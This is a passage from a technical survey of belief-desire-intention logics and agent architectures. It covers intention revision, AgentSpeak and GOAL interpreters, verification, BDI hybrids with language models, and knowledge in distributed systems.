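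Suppose a delivery robot has three sentences in its base:

1. It is raining.
2. If it is raining, the ramp is wet.
3. If the ramp is not slippery, it is not wet.

Its only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". The accounts attribute different beliefs to it.

| Sentence | Possible worlds | Deduction model | Explicit belief (Lorini) | Implicit belief (Lorini) |
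|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The ramp is wet | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The ramp is slippery | yes | no | no | yes |
| The ramp is slippery or it is not | yes | no | no | yes |

The robot uses modus ponens to infer from the rain that the ramp is wet. To conclude that the ramp is slippery, it would have to reason backwards through the third sentence, from "wet" to "slippery", and it has no rule for this. If the robot drives onto the ramp at full speed, the deduction model's explanation is that the robot had the information but could not use it. On the possible-worlds account, we would have to say that the robot did not believe one of the three sentences.

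The deduction model limits the kinds of inference an agent can make, but not the number of inferences. If the base contained a chain of a thousand conditionals, the robot would believe the final conclusion, however little time it had. A designer can represent a shortage of time only by weakening the inference rules.

Implicit belief has the same closure as belief in the possible-worlds account, but Lorini's definition grounds the accessibility relation in an actual system. If a robot stores sentences, someone who reads its memory can work out which states are compatible with those sentences. The robot's belief base need not satisfy KD45. If the base contains a contradiction, no state is compatible with it, so the robot implicitly believes everything, while its explicit beliefs stay the same. The compatible states may also contain different bases, so the robot does not automatically believe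 that it has the beliefs it has.

### Intentions as parts of a plan

Konolige and Martha Pollack argued in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993) that the usual truth rule suits intention even less than belief. Their theory represents an agent's intentions as items in a structure. The content of each item is a proposition, which they identify with the set of possible worlds where it is true. An agent intends φ only if the set of worlds where φ is true is exactly the content of one of these items. It is not enough for φ to be true in every world where the agent's intentions succeed.

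Ann can therefore intend to have her tooth treated without intending pain, even if she is certain that treatment hurts. Treatment is painless in some possible worlds, although she believes none of them is actual, so the set of worlds where she is treated differs from the set where she feels pain. Su and colleagues' logic of preference lists propositions in much the same way. Konolige and Pollack add a graph that records which intentions are means to which others. Ann's graph might link phoning the dentist to having the treatment, but it would not include pain.

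This comes closer to the ordinary reason for denying that Ann intends the pain, and it does not depend on her changing her mind or having a painless goal world. The graph also separates side effects from means, which neither strong nor weak realism can do. But the theorist has to put the right items in the graph. The theory describes how Ann's intentions are organised but does not explain why she adopted phoning as a means.

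In this structure, "deliver the parcel" and "deliver the parcel and either wake the baby or not" still have the same set of worlds as their content, so a robot that intends one also intends the other. To tell them apart, the structure would have to store sentences, as the deduction model does for belief.

### A database of commitments with dates

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, use a household robot called Bobby to introduce the problem of revising stored beliefs and intentions. The first version of Bobby drops whatever it is doing to start each new order, so it never finishes anything. The second leaves every task until the last moment to keep its schedule free. When it goes out for groceries, an open bridge delays it and it reaches the shop after closing time. The third keeps a timetable but cannot rearrange it. At noon it begins three hours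 of cleaning, so it misses its shopping at two and never cooks the dinner.

A persistent goal would not prevent the second failure, because it only commits an agent to succeeding at some point. Yoav Shoham proposed a way to handle times in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). In his proposal, a planner chooses what to do, one database stores its beliefs, and another stores its intentions. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) quotes a later description by Shoham, in which each database must be consistent both internally and with the other. Shoham later developed these ideas with Jacob Banks and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely in Timeful, an intelligent calendar application.

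In van Zee and colleagues' version, an intention is a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time for doing it. Time runs in numbered steps, the agent does one action at each step, and every action has a single outcome. Beliefs describe a tree of possible futures, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, but the formulas mention times explicitly. For example, do(cook)₁ means that Bobby cooks at time 1.

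The theory distinguishes two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* are about what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent decides. *Weak beliefs* are everything that follows from the strong beliefs together with the assumption that the agent will carry out its intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, it weakly believes that it will have food at time 1, so it can plan a meal.

This arrangement is stricter than Bratman's asymmetry thesis, since an agent now believes that it will do whatever it intends. But distinguishing the two kinds of belief removes the confusion in the story of Little Nell. Dudley's belief that she will be saved is weak because it depends on his own intention, and his strong beliefs still allow that she might die.

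### Which intentions fit the beliefs

Van Zee and colleagues follow Shoham in requiring an agent that intends an action to believe that the action's results will follow. The agent need not believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. For example, Bobby may plan a dinner for guests who have not yet confirmed, and must drop the plan only on learning that they aren't coming. This requirement is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence, which would also require Bobby to fill in the steps that the plan needs.

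Applying the idea to several intentions at once takes some care. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave the database perspective its first formal theory in 2010. They counted intentions as coherent with beliefs if there is a possible course of events on which each intended action's precondition is true at the time planned for that action. Suppose that Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment, but not both, and intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1. If it buys nothing at time 0, it can afford food at time 0 and still has the money for equipment at time 1. Both preconditions are true on this course of events, so the intentions pass the test, although Bobby cannot carry them both out.

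Van Zee and colleagues therefore introduce preconditions for whole sequences of actions. Here pre(food, equip)₀ means that the conditions are right for buying food at time 0 and then equipment at time 1. Intentions are coherent with strong beliefs if those beliefs do not rule out the precondition of the whole sequence. Where the timetable has gaps, it is enough that some way of filling them would work. For food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, the agent must not rule out

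◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(food, x, equip)₀

that is, the possibility that for some action x at time 1, it could do all three in order.

The actions that fill the gaps can be unwelcome. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that Bobby can afford both purchases only by robbing a bank at time 1. The two intentions are then coherent, and Bobby weakly believes that it will rob a bank. The robbery is not in its intention database, so Bobby doesn't intend it, even though it is a necessary means and not a mere side effect. The planner has to reject such a plan, because coherence alone doesn't rule it out.

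According to a further theorem, coherent intentions always give consistent weak beliefs, but consistent weak beliefs do not guarantee coherence. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate the second claim with intentions to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, but the example fails because Bobby strongly believes that it cannot buy both, which contradicts the weak belief that it will. A better example is possible because, in their models, a precondition is sufficient but not necessary for an action to be possible. Suppose Bobby is sure that it will not have enough money for food, but in some possible future it gets food anyway, perhaps because the grocer doesn't charge it. Assuming that it will buy the food leads to no contradiction, but the intention is incoherent because the precondition is false in every future.

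### An update that makes an action impossible

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, then finds that the grocer's is shut. Bobby first revises its strong beliefs without regard to its intentions. This order prevents wishful thinking, since wanting to cook cannot count as evidence that the shop is open. Bobby then removes only as many intentions as it must to restore coherence, and the weak beliefs follow from what is left.

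| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong beliefs | Bobby can buy food at time 0. It can cook at time 1 only if it has bought food. | Bobby cannot buy food at time 0. It can cook at time 1 only if it has bought food. |
| Intentions | (food, 0), (cook, 1) | none |
| Weak beliefs about its actions | It will buy food and then cook, and the meal will be ready at time 2. | It will not do either. |

The closed shop directly affects only the first intention. Bobby loses the second because its remaining beliefs rule out cooking without shopping. If Bobby had believed there might be food in the cupboard, it would have kept the intention to cook. If a new order to buy equipment at time 1 had arrived with the news, Bobby could now have accepted it.

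In the table, Bobby changes only its belief about the shop, but logic does not require this. An agent could react to the news by deciding that it can cook without ingredients after all, and its new beliefs would still be consistent. A theory of revision has to define which such changes are acceptable.

### Postulates for revision

For beliefs, van Zee and colleagues use the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It lays down conditions on any rational revision. The agent must accept the new information. If this is compatible with its old beliefs, it simply adds it to them, and as long as the information is consistent, the resulting beliefs must be too. For intentions there are five further postulates:

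- P1: The resulting intentions are coherent with the strong beliefs.
- P2: The agent adopts the new intention if that intention is coherent on its own, even at the cost of all the others.
- P3: If the new intention fits with all the existing ones, the agent keeps them all.
- P4: The agent adds nothing except the new intention.
- P5: The agent drops no intention that it could have kept alongside those that remain.

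Under P2, the latest order always wins, as it did with the first Bobby. Van Zee and colleagues reply that, as in AGM theory, somebody decides whether to accept the input before the revision begins. The planner must then provide the stability that Bratman wanted from intentions, because the database does not protect them from new orders.

P5 allows some choice. Suppose a new task leaves time either for a visit to the bank or for two small errands. Bobby may keep either the bank visit or the two errands, because either way it could not put back anything it dropped. Van Zee and colleagues compare P5 to the parsimony requirement in *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010), which had earlier proposed a more general framework for revising beliefs, desires and intentions together.

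The main result is a representation theorem. A revision satisfies all the postulates if and only if it can be defined by a plausibility ordering of models for each state of belief, together with a selection function. The agent's new beliefs describe the most plausible models in which the new information is true, and the selection function then determines which intentions to keep. Two models rank equally if they contain the same tree, even if the agent takes different paths through it, because strong beliefs do not depend on the agent's path. The revision also has a time horizon, since no single formula could in general sum up beliefs about an endless future.

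For beliefs, the theorem replaces a list of conditions with a ranking of possible situations, which a programmer could build. It is much less informative about intentions. The five conditions on the selection function restate P1 to P5 for sets of models, so the theorem provides no ranking of intentions from which the choice could be derived.

Icard, Pacuit and Shoham had stated a representation theorem of the same kind, with AGM-style postulates for beliefs and roughly corresponding ones for intentions. The later theory repairs their logic and their definition of coherence, and its axioms are complete. In *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007), Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojtek Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge instead defined particular operators for revising an agent's mental state, and a logic for investigating their effects. A designer can learn from this how one kind of agent will behave,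 whereas a representation theorem covers every agent that satisfies the postulates. More recently, researchers have extended the database perspective to actions with uncertain outcomes and to groups of agents that share commitments.

### What a closed set of beliefs leaves out

Shoham writes of databases, but the belief database in van Zee and colleagues' theory contains every logical consequence of its contents. Only the intentions are stored as separate items. Van Zee and colleagues mention the alternative of revising a finite base, but they choose a logically closed set because it suits the theorem they want to prove.

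What an agent believes after a revision can depend on which sentences it stores. Suppose one robot stores "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ramp is wet", while another stores "it is raining" and "the ramp is wet". The two bases have the same consequences. Now both robots learn that it is not raining. If each removes only the sentence that this contradicts, the first no longer has a reason to think that the ramp is wet, but the second still has that sentence in its base. This difference seems right, since the second robot may have seen the wet ramp for itself. The AGM postulates, however, require both robots to revise their beliefs in the same way, because those beliefs have the same consequences.

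Similarly, whether an intention survives revision depends only on whether the action is still possible, not on whether there is still a reason for it. Once his friend has promised to bring beer, Thomason's Alex strongly believes that there will be beer whatever he does. But he could still go and buy some, so his intention remains coherent, and by P3 he must keep it, even though the database contains the information he needs to see that the errand is pointless. Likewise, if Bobby intends to fetch a large pot for a meal it can no longer cook, it must keep that intention as long as it is able to fetch the pot.

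Bratman's rule would let Bobby drop its intention to fetch the pot, because it has abandoned the intention that fetching the pot served. Applying that rule would require the database to record which intentions serve which others, as Konolige and Pollack's graph does, but the database lists only actions and times.

### From a high-level intention to its steps

The missing links between means and ends are part of a wider complaint by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), whose *BDI logics for BDI architectures* identifies three problems that the main BDI logics leave open. First, practical work on building agents and formal work on logics developed separately, and neither helped the other. Second, few of the logics deal with revising intentions or with desires that contradict each other, and there is no generally accepted logical account of intention. Third, few publications connect intention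 with closely related concepts such as action, planning and belief change.

Desires are "paraconsistent", meaning that contradictory desires do not imply every other desire. Someone may want both to go out this evening and to stay at home without wanting everything else. KARO does not allow this.

As a remedy, Herzig and colleagues recommend closer links with research on automated planning, reasoning about actions, and belief revision and update. Revision corrects a belief that was already wrong, while update responds to a change in the world. Bobby revises its belief that the grocer's is open if it learns that the shop has been shut all day, and updates that belief if it learns that the shop has just closed. The difference matters for intentions because in the second case Bobby might have bought food by going earlier, which is a reason to schedule shopping differently next time.

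Herzig, Laurent Perrussel, Zhanhao Xiao and Dongmo Zhang had already applied planning ideas to the database perspective in *Refinement of Intentions* (2016). They start from Bratman's view that intentions about the future are usually high-level plans, which an agent cannot execute as they stand. An agent that intends to make dinner between two and six, for example, refines this intention by adding lower-level ones, such as buying ingredients at two and cooking at five. The new intentions must fit the rest of the database, and together they must bring about the result of the high-level action. The agent may refine these in turn, until it reaches basic actions that it can perform directly.

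Refinement adds the steps that an existing intention requires, so it covers the part of means-end coherence that van Zee and colleagues' theory leaves out. It is not a revision in their sense, because under P4 a revision adds only the intention that the planner has supplied. The high-level intention also stays in the database, linked to the steps that are instrumental to it. If the guests cancel and Bobby gives up on dinner, these links show that the shopping trip may no longer have a purpose.

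Refinement also handles Singh's cafeteria agent better than Cohen and Levesque's definitions or KARO's single commitment. The agent can have separate high-level intentions to serve a coffee and to serve a tea, pick up a cup, and refine whichever intention matches the pot that is ready. But refinement does not determine when the agent should settle the details. A robot that refines "make dinner" at a quarter to six satisfies the definition if a quick enough recipe exists, and until then it may behave like the Bobby that left everything to the last moment.

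## From a BDI logic to a running program

Designers can use a BDI logic to specify an agent, to run it, or to verify that finished code meets the specification. The most direct way to run the agent would be to have a theorem prover derive each action from the axioms. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reject this because there is no limit on how long a proof may take, and the agent has to react to a changing world. They would use a theorem prover only offline, to reason about how the agent will behave. For the agent itself, they propose a program that repeats a fixed cycle of steps on three data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions.

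### The interpreter cycle

In the ideal version, the program starts each cycle by reading a queue of events and generating options. It decides which options to adopt, adds them to its intentions, and performs an action if one is due. After collecting new events, it drops any desire or intention that has succeeded or become impossible. Rao and Georgeff consider this version faithful to the theory, but no computer could run it. Its sets of beliefs, desires and intentions would have to contain all their logical consequences, and the proof procedures this requires are not computable.

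They therefore describe a simpler program based on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first BDI systems, and its successor dMARS. Its beliefs are plain facts about the present, such as "the door is open", with no "if" or "or". The agent looks up ways to achieve its goals in a library of plans instead of working them out itself. Each plan has a trigger, a condition for using it, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans that the agent has started but not finished, and an agent may have several stacks at once.

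Most later systems keep this design. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, summarise the cycle in four steps:

1. The agent collects new events, which include requests, sensor readings and subgoals from the previous cycle.
2. It updates its beliefs to fit the sensor readings.
3. It selects plans for the new events. A plan for an outside event starts a new stack, and a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack that produced the subgoal.
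4. It executes the next step of the plan at the top of one stack.

Suppose that a delivery robot has the following four plans, in the notation of AgentSpeak(L), a language that Rao designed for BDI agents.

```
+!deliver : lift_works      <- take_lift; !enter; put_down.
+!deliver : not lift_works  <- climb_stairs; !enter; put_down.
+!enter   : door_open       <- walk_in.
+!enter   : not door_open   <- open_door; walk_in.
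```

The trigger comes before the colon, the condition after it, and the body after the arrow. An exclamation mark indicates a goal, so "!enter" in a body is a subgoal that the robot still has to find a plan for. If the lift works and the door is closed, the robot might deliver a parcel in five cycles.

| Cycle | New event | Stack after plan selection | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to deliver | take_lift; !enter; put_down | take_lift |
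| 2 | The robot senses that it is upstairs | !enter; put_down | !enter, which creates a subgoal event |
| 3 | The subgoal of entering | open_door; walk_in, on top of put_down | open_door |
| 4 | The robot senses that the door is open | walk_in, on top of put_down | walk_in |
| 5 | The robot senses that it is in the room | put_down | put_down |

The robot's beliefs are its stored facts about the lift, the door and its position, and its intention is the stack. The goal of delivering the parcel corresponds to a desire, although it appears only as the event that triggers a plan. De Silva and colleagues note that goals in these languages work rather like desires in a BDI logic, because the agent will pursue them at some point but the cycle determines the rest.

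In a BDI logic, an agent intends whatever is true in all its intention-accessible worlds. Rao and Georgeff model these worlds as time trees and regard the stack as an efficient way to represent the paths through them. In the first cycle, for instance, the robot's stack doesn't specify whether the door will already be open or the robot will have to open it, so the stack represents at least two paths. The interpreter works out the details of a path only when it reaches them.

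Looking up plans is fast, but it limits what an agent can do when no stored plan fits, as Meneguzzi and De Silva (2015) point out in *Planning in BDI agents*. Some systems therefore call a planner to build a new plan or to make an existing plan's condition true. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) instead derives plans from a logic of what agents can bring about.

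The theory of commitment also influenced practical systems. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. One agent worked out the best landing order and then followed the single-minded strategy. It kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Under standard decision theory, it would have had to recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed.

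### Goals to do and goals to be

The robot's goal of delivering the parcel is procedural, meaning it is a commitment to carry out some steps. Suppose the recipient meets the robot in the lift and takes the parcel. Even if the robot then believes that the parcel has arrived, this belief removes nothing from its stack, so it goes on to the room and tries to put down a parcel it no longer has. A declarative goal describes a state to bring about, and the agent drops it once it believes the state holds. According to de Silva and colleagues, PRS, Jason (a widely used version of AgentSpeak) and early versions of the language 3APL have procedural goals, while GOAL and later versions of 3APL have declarative ones.

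This difference matters when applying Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies to a program. All three strategies allow an agent to drop an intention once it believes that the intended result, φ, holds. A procedural goal doesn't specify φ, so a designer has to decide what result the delivery robot's plan is meant to achieve before she can check whether the robot is single-minded.

Programmers can add this information. In PRS and some other languages, a goal may include a failure condition, which describes when the goal has become unachievable or irrelevant. Such a condition could serve the same purpose as Cohen and Levesque's escape clause, letting the student stop climbing the dormitory wall when somebody opens the door. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) extends Jason and another language, ASTRA, with conditions on goals and with smaller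 plans inside larger ones. In one example, an agent invites bids for a task, and its subgoal of collecting them counts as achieved when every participant has replied or four seconds have passed.

### The grounding problem

A program determines which states the system can be in and how it can move between them, but not the accessibility relations that a BDI logic needs for beliefs, desires and intentions. Whoever builds the model stipulates these relations, and many different ones usually meet general conditions such as those of KD45. The grounding problem is that no general method derives the relations from an arbitrary program.

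In this example, a robot has one sensor, which reads either "open" or "closed" and is sometimes wrong. The system has four states. The last two columns show two possible accessibility relations for belief.

| State | Door | Sensor | Accessible if the robot trusts the sensor | Accessible if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | open | "open" | s1 | s1, s2 |
| s2 | closed | "open" | s1 | s1, s2 |
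| s3 | open | "closed" | s4 | s3, s4 |
| s4 | closed | "closed" | s4 | s3, s4 |

Both relations satisfy KD45. When the sensor reads "open", the robot believes that the door is open under the trusting relation, and has no belief about whether it is open under the cautious one. The program and its possible runs are the same in both cases. The cautious relation connects states that the robot cannot tell apart, and theorists of distributed systems use relations of this kind to define knowledge. But choosing it here is a further decision about what the operator should mean, because the BDI logic allows either relation.

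A system's designers may have such a relation in mind even if the program does not contain one. For OASIS, Rao and Georgeff assign a possible world to each wind speed an aircraft might meet, and a branch within that world to each route it might fly. Removing the branches with the wrong arrival time gives the desire worlds, and keeping only the best of the remaining branches gives the intention worlds. Instead of these trees, the implemented agents store current beliefs and desires, along with plans that include only the most fuel-efficient routes. Someone with only the code would have no reason to choose this set of worlds over another.

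Rao and Georgeff accept that an agent specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a separate data structure for each. They still recommend separate structures because these help the agent communicate with people and make the software easier to build and verify. The advice is sensible, but naming a data structure "beliefs" does not determine which logic of belief is true of it.

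### Checking a model and checking a program

The grounding problem matters most for verification. In model checking, an algorithm tests whether a formula is true in a given model. To check "the robot believes that the door is open", it first marks every state in which the door is open. It then marks every state from which only those states are belief-accessible, and these are the states in which the robot has the belief. It treats desires and intentions in the same way, and follows the transitions between states to check formulas about time. Because it works through a formula one part at a time, it needs only the model it was given.

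Rao and Georgeff published a model-checking method in 1993 that runs in polynomial time for suitable propositional BDI logics. This is much faster in the worst case than deciding whether a formula is valid, which means determining whether it holds in every possible model. But the running time depends on the size of the model, and models of software can be very large. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables give more than a million states.

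The method also needs the accessibility relations as part of its input. Suppose the robot with one sensor drives forward exactly when the sensor reads "open", and its designer wants to show that it drives forward only when it believes the door is open. A model checker confirms this under the trusting relation and finds a counterexample under the cautious one. Each answer is correct for its model. To learn something about her program, the designer has to justify one of the models, and the polynomial-time result does not help her do that.

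### Defining attitudes on program states

One response is to design a language in which every program has a precise mathematical meaning and then define the attitudes on its states. AgentSpeak(L) and 3APL get this meaning from an operational semantics, which describes the agent's complete state, including its beliefs and unfinished plans, and gives rules for moving to the next state. In AgentSpeak(L), if an event matches a plan's trigger and the plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs, the agent may put that plan on a stack. In 3APL, an agent's goals are small programs, and further rules let the agent replace one with another.

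A theorist can then define the agent as believing φ if φ follows from its stored facts, and as intending an action if the action is on one of its stacks. These definitions remove the need to stipulate a relation for each program, but the theorist must still choose what counts as following from the stored facts. Many agent languages treat a fact as false if it is not stored. Under that convention, a robot that has never looked at the door believes that the door is not open. If φ must instead follow by ordinary logical implication, the same robot has no belief either way. Jason also lets an agent store negative facts, so a programmer can distinguish believing that the door is closed from having no information about it.

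Such definitions also do not guarantee the axioms of a BDI logic. Suppose the lift breaks down after the delivery robot has chosen its plan but before it takes the first step. The robot updates its belief about the lift, but "take_lift" stays on the stack because the robot checked the plan's condition only when it selected the plan. It now intends to take a lift that it believes is out of order, which strong realism is meant to exclude. Rao and Georgeff's ideal interpreter avoids this by checking compatibility whenever it updates one of the three structures. In an ordinary agent language, the programmer has to add the check or prove that the situation cannot arise.

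Verification tools can look for such cases. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) puts a BDI agent in charge of a system's decisions and lists formal verification of those decisions as one benefit. Its example is the BDI language GWENDOLEN, whose programs the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) can verify exhaustively. AJPF runs the agent's actual code beforehand, so the checking does not slow the agent down. A designer can check, for instance, whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its goal location. AJPF determines what the agent believes from the agent's own belief base, so it does not need a separate BDI model.

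This is the most practical answer to the grounding problem for programs written in a BDI language. It applies only to programs with a belief base, and it concerns only the agent's decisions. If its position sensor is wrong, a robot may pass the test by coming to believe that it has arrived when it hasn't. To prove that the robot actually arrives, the designer also needs assumptions about its sensors and surroundings, much as Rao and Georgeff needed an axiom of true beliefs to infer success from belief.

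### GOAL and Cohen and Levesque's logic

The closest link between a BDI logic and a programming language concerns GOAL. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, designed the language around the commitment strategies from agent logics and gave it a proof system, which they used to prove an example program correct. An agent's mental state consists of a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, both of which contain logical formulas. The two attitudes have direct definitions:

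- The agent believes φ if φ follows from Σ.
- The agent has the goal φ if φ follows from some formula in Γ and does not follow from Σ.

In GOAL, the programmer writes decision rules that choose actions based on the agent's beliefs and goals. Under one such rule, a robot might take the lift if it has the goal that the parcel is upstairs and believes that the lift works. By default, the agent follows blind commitment, which means it keeps each goal until it believes the goal has been achieved. If the recipient carries the parcel upstairs first, the robot drops the goal and stops once it believes the parcel is there.

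In *GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic*, Hindriks and van der Hoek (2008) prove that the logic for verifying GOAL programs can be embedded in Cohen and Levesque's logic, meaning that each formula of the first can be translated into the second in a way that preserves what follows from what. Part of Cohen and Levesque's logic can therefore be used to prove properties of GOAL programs. Hindriks and van der Hoek also use this result to extend GOAL with goals about how a situation develops over time.

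The correspondence covers only a fragment of the original theory and omits much of what made it distinctive. A basic GOAL agent has beliefs about the current state but none about the future, so it cannot believe that φ will never be true. That belief is one of the two reasons Cohen and Levesque allow for dropping a persistent goal. If the parcel burns, a GOAL robot keeps the goal of delivering it, possibly for ever, unless the programmer adds a rule for this case. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal for ever, and their theorem that persistent goals come true depends on this assumption.

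The restriction to the present also affects the dentist problem. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, Ann acquires the goal of pain because she believes that treatment will *always* hurt. A GOAL agent can believe "if I am being treated now, I am in pain now", but this belief does not cover next week's appointment. The agent can therefore have treatment as a goal without having pain as a goal. This is the right result, but it depends on the agent being unable to foresee the pain.

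GOAL also defines goals slightly differently from Cohen and Levesque. Their achievement goals require the agent to believe that φ is false, whereas a GOAL agent only has to lack the belief that φ is true. Herzig and Longin made the same change to the original definition. GOAL agents do not store plans or intentions. They choose each action by applying their rules to the current mental state, so the language has no counterpart to INTEND1, which describes a commitment to a particular course of action.

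Hindriks, in *A verification logic for goal agents*, explains that it is difficult to find a logic that both fully characterises agent programs and connects them with a theory of agency, and that GOAL was designed for this purpose. The proof therefore succeeds in good part because of the language. The proof does not show how to interpret a PRS program, whose goals are procedures, or an ordinary program with no belief base.

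### BDI structures and language models

Recent systems combine BDI structures with large language models, which generate text and can also choose actions or call other software. This raises the grounding problem again, because a language model has no data structure reserved for beliefs or intentions. Some of these systems keep a BDI interpreter, while others use only the BDI vocabulary.

NatBDI belongs to the first group. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), it keeps the usual reasoning cycle but expresses beliefs and plans in ordinary language. It selects a plan by checking whether the agent's beliefs imply the plan's condition, using a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Users can then instruct the agent in their own words, and may be able to change a plan without retraining the system. But because the model replaces logical consequence, the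 definition of belief used for AgentSpeak no longer guarantees that beliefs are consistent or that the agent draws even simple conclusions from them. A designer would have to measure how often the model gets an inference wrong. ChatBDI also combines a language model with the BDI framework.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a clearer division of labour. A language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but a separate program uses explicit rules to decide which to adopt and when to revise them. For example, a plan might become an intention only after a feasibility check or a person's approval. The program then monitors whether the plan still fits the circumstances and follows a policy for how often to reconsider it. This is close to Bratman's filter and override mechanism. However, it is design advice, and a designer who followed it would still have to prove that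 her rules satisfied a particular commitment axiom.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of how older mechanisms survive in current systems, reaches a similar view of the hybrids. It finds that explicit BDI control still selects actions and verifies their execution, so the stored commitment takes precedence over the language model. But it finds that the hybrids lack a way of reconsidering intentions that designers could transfer between fields of application. Rao and Georgeff also left reconsideration to the designer, arguing that different applications need different commitment strategies.

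*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the idea of a lasting intention without the rest of the architecture. It gives a language-model agent a store of intentions, each with an identifier, an objective, an optional condition for acting on it, a note of whether it recurs, and references to supporting observations. An unresolved objective stays pending even if nobody mentions it again, and the system protects the related observations from deletion when memory runs short. If the user reschedules a task, the system keeps both the original instruction and the new one.

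This resembles a persistent goal. The record of supporting observations also shows why the agent has the intention, which van Zee and colleagues' database of actions and times does not. But the rule applies to the record, and the language model still has to interpret the record correctly and act at the right time. The record also has no field that links one intention to another, so it does not show which objectives are means to others or whether the agent could achieve them all.

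*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) uses the three attitudes more loosely, in a simulation of social behaviour where agents make decisions such as whether to adopt a new technology. A language model receives a description of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, together with its social position and memories, and produces an action. The beliefs include the agent's education and cues from the current situation, and the desires may include family recognition. The formula for this step lists the attitudes as inputs but imposes no condition on how they fit together, so an agent could intend something it believed impossible. The simulation therefore uses the terms of BDI logic without its axioms. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines standard terms for mental states that language models and logic-based agents could share.

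When a separate program controls the language model, a tool such as AJPF could in principle verify that program. The designer would treat the language model as part of the environment and check that the rules hold for every belief or plan it might supply within a specified range. She might prove that a robot never carries out a plan that nobody has approved. She could not prove in this way that the language model had described a camera image correctly or drafted a good plan.

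Researchers can also test commitments from outside. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent that promises to do something also calls a software tool that would let it keep the promise. Each test is a single exchange in English with simulated tools. The benchmark checks that the agent makes a suitable call, but not that the call's details match the promise, so an agent that promised a reminder for Tuesday and set one for Thursday could pass. It is closer to a test of Rao and Georgeff's axiom that intention leads to action than to a verification of it, and it works as a test only if a promise is good evidence of an intention.

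*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) argues that a purely behavioural definition of a goal makes no connection with the processes that produce the behaviour. It therefore looks for the missing state inside the language model, as an internal encoding of subgoals that is present while the model writes code and stays the same when the task is reworded. It also cites Cohen and Levesque's conditions for keeping and dropping a goal. An encoding that met these conditions would give the goal operator a basis in the model's actual states. Testing the conditions would still require a similar basis for belief, because they depend on what the agent believes about its success.

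## Attributing knowledge from the states a system can be in

In a BDI logic, whoever builds the model decides which worlds are compatible with an agent's beliefs. Theorists of distributed systems, which are networks of machines that communicate by messages, derive a similar relation from the states the system can be in. They define an agent's knowledge as whatever is true in every possible situation where the agent has the same internal state as it has now.

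In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) started from the way designers of distributed networks already talked. A designer might say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its packet has arrived and can safely send the next one. Formal proofs traditionally left such remarks out, which made the proofs hard to follow. Halpern and Moses gave the remarks an exact meaning so that proofs could use them.

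### Runs and local states

The definition requires a model of everything the system could do. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, build one from the following notions:

- A local state contains all the information that one agent has access to at a given moment.
- A global state combines the local states of all the agents with a state of the environment, which covers everything else that is relevant, such as messages in transit.
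- A run is one complete history of the system, with a global state for each moment.
- A system is a set of runs, one for each way that events could unfold.

A point is a particular moment in a particular run. Writing K_i φ for "agent i knows that φ", the rule is:

K_i φ is true at a point if and only if φ is true at every point of the system where agent i has the same local state.

This definition of knowledge is the usual truth rule for possible worlds, with points as the worlds. Suppose that in every run of a network, an acknowledgement reaches the sender only after the packet has arrived. Then a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows that the packet has arrived. If the system also includes runs in which a faulty receiver acknowledges lost packets, the sender does not know that the packet has arrived, even when it has.

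Halpern and Moses call the agent's state its view, and allow it to be anything that depends only on the agent's history, meaning its initial state and the messages it has sent and received. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets, but one whose view is its current internal state may forget, because two different histories can lead to the same state. An agent with the same view at every point still knows whatever is true throughout the system.

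### Why the laws of knowledge hold

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, and the laws of knowledge follow from this. Every point has the same local state as itself, so whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent has the same local state at two points, any point that shares that state with one also shares it with the other, so the agent knows the same things at both. Therefore, if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and if it does not know φ, it knows that it does not. Together with the axiom K, these laws make up the logic S5, which is KD45 plus the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

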